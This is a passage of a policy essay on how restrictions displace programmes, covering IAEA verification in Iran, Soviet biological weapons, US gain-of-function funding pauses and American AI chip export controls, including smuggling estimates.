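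The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By late November 2026 it had not verified Iran's stockpile for 17 months. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April that inspectors had sealed the material on their last visit and needed to check that it was still there (UN Geneva, 2026). Dawn reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly at the entrance. The images can't show whether the vehicles were removing uranium, clearing rubble or guarding the site.

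The fourth enrichment plant is just as hard to interpret. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think it is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran said in February that the plant, too, had come under attack. Iran's declaration of the plant is slight evidence against a hidden programme, because a government planning to keep a plant secret would not normally announce it, but its refusal since then to say where the plant is suggests there may be one.

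That refusal may be only weak evidence of a hidden plant. A government hiding one would keep inspectors out, but so would a government with nothing to hide if it feared that any location it gave them might become a target. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a hidden plant at 30%, and thought Iran would refuse access 95% of the time if it had one and 80% if it didn't. The refusal should then raise the estimate only to 34%. The Western governments reply that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspections, which addresses Iran's claim that inspections are impracticable but not its fear of more bombing.

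The lack of rebuilding is weak evidence too, because Iran would leave the ruins alone whether it had given up enrichment or moved it to a place nobody was watching. Grossi told the Security Council in October that since June 2025 his agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. In the same speech, according to Europa Press' *El OIEA no ve indicios de que Irán haya reconstruido* (2026), he said that nothing could replace access to the sites.

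### Did force stop the programme?

The case for force is that it removed the known plants when little else had slowed them. In the three months to May 2025, Iran added about 134 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, roughly a bomb's worth every month. That production stopped after the June 2025 strikes, and nobody has reported that it has resumed. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) quotes written testimony by Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it.

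Defenders of the strikes can also argue that inspectors were a poor safeguard. An opposition group exposed Natanz, and Western intelligence services found Fordow. Israel stole the archive and knew where to find Iran's scientists, so a new plant would have to escape Israeli spies whether or not the IAEA was in the country.

Opponents reply that bombing destroyed the plants that inspectors knew best, and led Iran to end the monitoring that could reveal new ones. The uranium, the uncounted centrifuges and most of the expertise probably remain. Ali Larijani, then Iran's security chief, said in a September 2025 interview reported by Iran International that a technology "can't be taken away" once a country has discovered it. He had a reason to sound defiant, but Kemp's research on centrifuges supports his claim. The attacks have probably also made Iran's leaders value a weapon more, as Israel's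 strike on Osirak seems to have done with Saddam Hussein.

Espionage can only partly replace inspections. Spies found Fordow while it was a large construction site. A hall with a hundred centrifuges would be much harder to find, and Iran would need no more than that if it used its 60% stockpile. Even an intelligence service that is right about a site cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium without seals, scales and access.

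The June 2025 strikes are easier to justify on nuclear grounds than the 2026 campaign. They stopped fast and dangerous production for at least 17 months, although the 2015 agreement held Iran to much lower levels for about three and a half years with inspectors present. By Gabbard's account, the 2026 campaign had no rebuilding to stop. After three months of war, The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reported no major change in the agency's assessment, but the war had ended the inspections that Iran had been allowing at its undamaged sites.

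Both campaigns also began during negotiations. Iranian and American officials were due to meet two days after Israel's first strikes in June 2025, and they were due to meet in Vienna in March 2026 when the second campaign began. Iranian leaders considering another deal will remember this and the American withdrawal in 2018, and outside governments will remember that Iran concealed Fordow for years. Grossi said in April that the 2015 agreement could not be the basis for a new one because the programme had changed too much. Any replacement would have to begin with a count of the uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have to reveal where they are before it knew whether the bombing was over.

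## Biological research, where little can be seen from outside

In Iran, inspectors at least know how much uranium they are looking for. Nobody can make a similar count for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample and destroy it quickly. Equipment is not reliable evidence of a weapons programme either, since the same fermenters make vaccines and antibiotics. Outsiders have learned about secret programmes mostly from accidents and defectors. Civilian biologists, by contrast, publish their results, so outsiders can more easily see where they go when a government restricts their work.

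### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows defensive and medical research on the same organisms. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cross (2021) writes that American officials doubted that Moscow would accept on-site inspection, and that the American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

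The Soviet Union expanded its weapons work almost immediately. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs while many of its institutes worked on weapons for the defence ministry. By the late 1980s it had more than 30,000 employees, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head.

A treaty like this can do little to restrain a government that wants the weapons. The convention offered hardly any reward for complying. In the earlier worked example, no reward would be large enough to secure compliance if the detection rate were zero, because a government that cheated would never face the penalty and would keep the reward forever.

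Many Soviet officials also believed the United States was cheating. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and part of its main site, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre. Biopreparat was a weapons programme with a medical cover, and a suspicious analyst in Moscow could easily have taken the centre for the same thing.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the Bush administration rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still calls verification the regime's "elusive" layer.

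### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet explanation plausible, then mapped the victims' movements. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat could hardly have produced.

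The outbreak revealed nothing about Biopreparat, because the laboratory belonged to the defence ministry. It may also have displaced some of the work. According to Alibek, Soviet leaders responded by moving anthrax production to a new Biopreparat plant beside a civilian factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and knew far more about the organisation as a whole.

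Defectors are unusually good witnesses to a programme's purpose, because only someone who received the orders can explain what a fermentation plant in a satellite photograph was for. Pasechnik and Alibek also told investigators where to look and which cover stories to expect.

Their knowledge had limits. Soviet managers kept projects separate, so a Biopreparat director might know little about the military's laboratories. Neither man could report on anything that happened after he left. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, which gave him a reason to stress the threat, and other scientists doubt some of his claims about particular weapons. His testimony is most reliable where somebody could check it, as American officials did when they visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 and found the plant he had run.

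### What the visits achieved

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any weapons work and kept them out of some rooms, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research. Alibek joined the return visit to American sites that December and later wrote that it convinced him the American programme had ended.

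Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to any non-military biological site, with military sites to follow. Western teams visited more Russian plants in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, which made animal vaccines, they found hardened bunkers that a vaccine factory would not need. Russian experts visited private companies in return, including the American drug maker Pfizer, and claimed to have found suspicious features there too.

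The process collapsed in the mid-1990s before anyone had visited the main Russian military laboratories. It had helped confirm that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation and made its civilian cover much harder to keep up. But it could not establish whether the military programme had ended, because work was most likely to have continued in the laboratories that were never visited. The US State Department has asserted since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and the US government has published little evidence.

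### Paying the scientists and dismantling Stepnogorsk

Biopreparat's institutes lost most of their state funding in the 1990s, and Western governments worried that the staff would sell their skills abroad. Iranian recruiters approached some of them, and a few reportedly took jobs in Iran. In 1994 the United States, the European Union and Japan began paying former weapon scientists for civilian research through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The centre served nuclear and missile specialists as well as biologists.

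The best evidence on these payments comes from Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, who surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but the survey measured only stated intentions, and the scientists who won grants may also have had better prospects at home.

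The grants also kept teams together in their old institutes. In 2000 the US Congress's audit office warned that the money could sustain Russia's biological weapons infrastructure and its scientists' skills. I think the payments were still worth making, because they discouraged emigration and gave foreigners a reason to visit the laboratories regularly. But that access depended on Russian consent, and Russia left the centre in 2015.

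Dismantling produced a more durable result. By Alibek's account, the plant at Stepnogorsk could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent during a wartime mobilisation. Kazakhstan inherited it when the Soviet Union broke up. With American money, contractors destroyed the equipment and eventually demolished the main buildings. This removed a large production site for good, but Kazakhstan had no use for the plant and wanted to be rid of it. Russia's own military laboratories kept operating and remained closed to visitors.

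### The American funding pause of 2014

The United States has also restricted civilian experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. These experiments are often called "gain-of-function" research, a loose term covering any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the policy to two bird flu studies that caused a public argument in 2011 and 2012. The researchers and their colleagues, 39 people in all, voluntarily agreed to pause similar work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

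The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Because the pause covered every federal agency, Epstein points out, it removed any suspicion that one might fund what another could not.

Some of the work continued through official exceptions. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them later received funding case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials had not yet decided what to do about a handful of the others when the pause ended in December 2017.

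Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), officials could also help a team redirect its project to experiments outside the pause. The team would keep its people and funding, but I wouldn't count this as displacement, because the team would have dropped the experiments the government objected to.

Moving abroad did not always let researchers escape the pause either. It put on hold approved proposals from Ron Fouchier, who worked on bird flu in the Netherlands and hoped to resubmit them when the pause ended. The American government could delay his work in Rotterdam because it was funding that work.

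The more obvious gap was that the pause did not apply to privately funded experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued in 2017 that it should. According to Epstein, even the 2024 policy covered only government-funded research, and extending it would have required new regulations or a new law. Privately funded teams had no duty to report such work to the agencies running the pause, so official figures can't show how much of it there was.

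### The executive order of May 2025

In his order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), President Trump blamed the previous administration for weak oversight. The order led to a much broader halt. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave grant holders twelve days to review their own projects and report any that met the order's definition. A permanent policy followed in July 2026.

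| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any biological agent or toxin |
| Exceptions | Urgent need for public health or national security | None | None for "dangerous" work, but "potential" cases go to review |
| Research abroad | Same rule as at home | Funding ended where the country was "of concern" or had poor oversight, otherwise suspended | Barred or restricted on similar grounds |
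| Private money | Not covered | Unfunded collaborations covered if NIH supported them | Institutions with federal funding must monitor some of it |
| Projects known to be affected | 21 paused, 10 later funded | More than 40 suspended by July 2025, another 172 flagged | Flagged projects remained paused |

The figures for 2025 come from Treatment Action Group (2025), a health advocacy organisation that opposed the suspensions and drew partly on press reports. It counted at least 22 tuberculosis research awards among those suspended. It objects that most of these projects studied how the bacterium already resists drugs or the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) protested that the suspensions would slow work on treatments and diagnostics.

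NIH staff had tried to narrow the list. NIH said in a statement, reposted by OncoDaily as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects met the definition, and that its deputy director had ordered them to submit every possible case. The 2025 numbers therefore measure how widely NIH searched and are poor evidence of how much dangerous research was under way.

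The 2026 policy draws a finer line. It bans federal support for "dangerous" work but sends a project that only "could potentially" produce one of the listed outcomes to an independent review board (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A suspended project could therefore become fundable again with its experiments unchanged. A count of "gain-of-function" projects before and after the policy would fall because the definition had changed.

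The policy also tries to block some forms of displacement. It restricts foreign collaboration, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists penalties that include up to five years without federal funding. A university that breaks the rules therefore risks its other grants, but a private company that receives no federal money has much less to lose.

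NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until agencies had set up the review board and issued guidance, which were due in October and November 2026. The published figures cover suspensions but don't show how many teams have since abandoned their work, redesigned it or found other funding.

### A natural experiment with stem cells

Research on human embryonic stem cells is useful here only as an analogue. The American government restricted funding for this open field, and economists could measure what its scientists did next. The research was never a weapons programme, and its opponents objected to the destruction of embryos.

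In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed, though scientists could still use private money for new ones. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited important stem-cell papers published before the decision. For comparison they mainly used papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was a breakthrough of the same period and was not affected by the new rules. If American work had fallen behind in both fields, the cause would probably have been something other than the stem-cell policy.

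They estimated that American output was 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Output could still have grown. If a field would otherwise have gone from 100 papers a year to 200, a 35–40% shortfall would leave it at 120 to 130.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Furman and colleagues attribute the almost complete recovery at elite universities to scientists' success in finding other funds. The shortfall was also smaller for papers with foreign co-authors, probably because the foreign partners worked under looser rules. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. California voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, but legal challenges delayed most of the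 money, so it can't explain the start of the recovery.

Citations are an imperfect measure, as Furman and colleagues acknowledge. If American scientists had stopped citing the controversial papers to avoid attention, their output would have seemed to fall even if their research had not changed. The policy also began everywhere on the same date, which makes its effects harder to separate from those of other events in 2001, though the comparison with RNA interference helps.

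By the test used for nuclear programmes, this was partial displacement. The research kept its purpose, and many of the same people continued it with different funding and sometimes with partners abroad. Scientists at less prestigious universities had fewer ways round the rules, so the policy changed who did the research more than whether it was done.

Furman and colleagues expected researchers to work around a restriction most often when their field is exciting, other funding is available and they reject the reason for the rule. Pathogen research fits these conditions less well. Its scientists disagree about whether the riskiest experiments should happen, and secure laboratories are expensive to run without government money. I therefore expect that less of it moved after 2014 than in the stem-cell case. This would be hard to test with citation counts, because only 11 of the 21 paused projects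 received no exemption.

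## Companies under export controls: trade and court records on AI chips

Chinese AI developers under American export controls have money and skilled staff but need chips, whereas the biologists who lost American grants needed other money. The controls are meant to keep Chinese developers well short of American computing power, not to stop them training models, so they would succeed by holding the programme at a lower level. Since the people and the purpose stay where they were, nearly all the evidence about displacement concerns material, specifically how many chips reached Chinese developers anyway and how.

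### How the controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. Most of the chips are Nvidia's, designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan. The rules cover these chips because they contain American technology.

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Researchers convert different chips to "H100-equivalents" to add them up.

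Each change in the rules changed what companies bought and where they bought it. Much of the history below comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth.

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections between chips |
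| October 2023 | Lower limits, and a ban on supplying Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | Nvidia designed the weaker H20, and chip imports grew in Southeast Asia |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 too | Smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of chips in about three months |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | China restricted H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the much stronger H200 | Effect on legal shipments still uncertain in April |
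| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese firms | Too early to tell |

### Smuggling

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege the arrival of only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they think at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

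Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations against Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Courts have confirmed very little of the total. A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports a figure of 1,776 chips, less than 1% of the total.

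Researchers who estimate total smuggling from known cases have to guess how much went undetected. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It draws on reporting by six news outlets and on 132 online listings for controlled chips. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) had expected thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, which overlaps only with the bottom of the later range.

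Epoch AI estimates that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because Epoch AI puts the detection rate anywhere between 10% and 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, and investigators and journalists found 80% of the smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. It would be 600,000 if they found 25%, and 1.5 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI's middle value of 25% is influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught at a similar rate.

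The two studies agree fairly well for 2024, but Epoch AI's model partly builds on CNAS's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold difference in one product is hard to dismiss, although two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

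Research that traces individual shipments has found much less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5 per cent of the alleged Supermicro sales. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips through little-known intermediaries. These records are good evidence that particular chips moved, but they are a poor guide to the total number.

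Prosecutions are an even more selective sample. They cover smuggling that American investigators discovered, could prove and had the power to charge. Dealers inside China are mostly out of their reach, and have little reason to hide from local police because selling controlled chips isn't illegal there. More indictments could mean more smuggling or just more investigators. Cases also surface late. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Commerce put the company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, only on 23 November 2026.

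Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing may have changed little. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing has almost no effect, because Commerce left out a provision that would extend it to chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. That seems right for the best chips, but McGuire may have found a gap for weaker ones.

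The penalty needed to deter smuggling depends heavily on the chance of being caught. In the worked example's terms, and ignoring running costs, a 25% chance makes smuggling unprofitable only if the smuggler expects a penalty of more than three times the profit. At 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the profit. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget.

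### Chips under other names

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and in 2020 US rules cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC had made chips of that design for Sophgo, a Chinese company not then under such restrictions. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States later blacklisted it.

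CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. At about a third of an H100's performance each, 2 million chips would amount to around 650,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If the allegations are accurate, Huawei gained this computing power by placing ordinary factory orders under another company's name.

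Listed firms could also buy through unlisted subsidiaries, because the Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms. BIS wanted to stop listed firms from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule combines listed firms' stakes, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another. It would not cover a company that listed firms control through board seats but own less than half of.

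The rule was in force for about six weeks before Washington suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. In return, China suspended its own limits on exports of rare earths, which many American manufacturers need. The order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension by two months to match an extension of the truce. The rule has not been repealed, and it will return to force on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

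China kept this gap open by threatening to cause shortages for American manufacturers. But the suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because a separate rule already bars sales of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China.

### Training in other countries

For several years, Chinese companies could apparently rent the advanced chips they were unable to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers as chip sales to China fell. New data centres in those countries supplied computing to customers in China. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had trained models on Nvidia chips in such data centres.

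This was displacement to another country, and much of it was apparently legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover computing as a service because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule has always prohibited supplying chips abroad for this purpose. Companies that relied on the older advice will probably contest that.

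Nobody has a good figure for how much computing Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for rent worldwide. Chinese firms could have used at most that amount, and surely used far less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know the amount either unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

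BIS issued a rule on renting remote access to AI chips in mid-November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an equivalent of about 750 H100s. That is less than a third of one 2,400-chip order that smugglers reportedly handled. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading one job across them.

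The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, welcomed it for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence, so its results won't be visible until well into 2027.

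The rule will be difficult to enforce. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products and posts. A company like ByteDance needs a great many chips for this, and an outsider who sees them running can't easily tell whether they are ranking videos or training a language model. Suppliers must also check who ultimately owns their customers' customers.

Restricting rental has a drawback for Washington too. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in a commentary for CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. The owner of a rented chip can monitor how a customer uses it or cut off access, which isn't possible with a chip smuggled into China. If the new rule drives customers from rented chips to smuggled ones, American officials will see less of what China is doing. If those customers can't find replacements, China will have less computing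 power. Which effect is larger depends on how hard smuggling is, and the estimates above leave that very uncertain.

### Huawei's chips and Chinese lithography

Chinese developers have been slow to switch to domestic chips, a switch that would make the controls irrelevant. By 2025 they had built 22 notable models whose hardware was known, according to CNAS, and only two used Chinese chips. American chips were faster, had better software and were easier to get in quantity. In June 2025 an American export control official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had a reason to make the controls look effective, and Huawei does not publish its output.

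The main obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines to print a single layer in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

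Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Factory production requires much more than a light source, including extremely precise mirrors and reliable operation around the clock.

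### Licensed sales to China

The United States has also sold China weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s. They paid around $80,000 for each H100's worth of processing, while an H100 itself cost about $25,000. This comparison overstates the extra cost, because the H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than its TPP suggests. But the rules did make computing for training much more expensive.

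The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) went further, moving chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 to case-by-case review if their memory speed is also below a set limit. The H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, qualifies. Yet under the later data-centre rule, a supplier needs a licence before a Malaysian data centre can rent about 750 H200s to a Chinese customer.

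These sales are an unusual inducement because China promised nothing in return. Supporters hope that Chinese developers will keep using Nvidia chips if they can buy them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers. CNAS (2026) objects that chips are scarce, so each one exported to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers.

China's government undermined the supporters' plan by restricting H20 imports after Washington allowed them again, giving up computing power in the short term to protect its own chipmakers. An American offer of better chips may therefore not reduce China's efforts to replace them. It probably did reduce smuggling for a while, since Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when H20 sales became legal again.

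### The bargain with G42

The US government made a specific request of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials worried that American technology would leak to China through G42, and in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting the company.

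G42 agreed to remove Chinese hardware and said it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a board seat, under an agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that is also part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, had taken over the fund holding the Chinese stakes. By the test of people, money, material and purpose, the money had moved to a new name under the same control. This matters less than G42's promise to remove Huawei equipment, because a minority stake in ByteDance does not give China any chips. No public audit confirms how completely G42 kept that promise.

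The Financial Times later reported that, according to American intelligence from 2022, technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped the Chinese military extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The intelligence is not public. If it is correct, the original worry was justified, but the transfer came before the bargain, so it is not evidence that G42 broke it.

G42 is still the best example here of an inducement that changed a company's behaviour. It had a great deal to gain, and because the chips arrive in instalments, like the payments in Spaniel's model, Washington can withhold the next shipment if G42 cheats. The United States has kept that leverage. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips sent to the Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

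### How much computing China lost

Epoch AI describes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations as a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home, so that supply is about 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 smuggled gives China a rough total of nearly 1.9 million, or 8–9% of the world's 22 million or so. Epoch AI also finds that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership records have gaps, however, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to unidentified "other" customers.

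A rough estimate of how much computing smuggling replaced depends on a guess about what China would have bought without the controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China usually provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would have had 20% of the world's AI computing without the controls, it would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Legal purchases and domestic chips left it 3.2 million short of that, and smuggling made up about a fifth of the shortfall. With Epoch AI's low and high estimates, the share ranges from about a tenth to a half. Counting rented computing would raise the share, perhaps by a lot. Even so, smuggling on this scale seems to have replaced only part of what China lost.

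Chinese developers themselves report a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Companies that are behind may find it convenient to blame chips, but they are also disclosing a weakness to customers and investors, which firms don't usually do without reason.

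China trails the United States by less in model quality than in chip ownership. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range four to 14) on its index, which combines many tests. It also reports that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, which include many of China's strongest, have trailed closed models by four months on average. The second figure covers models from more than one country, so it doesn't establish that the Chinese lag has shrunk.

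In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its results on 35 tests. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so the comparisons probably favour K3.

### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

The case that controls slow China rests on its shortage of computing power. A developer with few chips can still put most of them into one impressive model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving users, as Lin described. The seven-month lag may therefore understate the damage. On this view, the controls have done more to reduce the number of good models China can develop and run than the quality of its best one.

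But the seven-month lag alone can't show that the controls work. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rules, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. American companies also had more money, more experience and a head start, so the lag might have been about the same without the controls.

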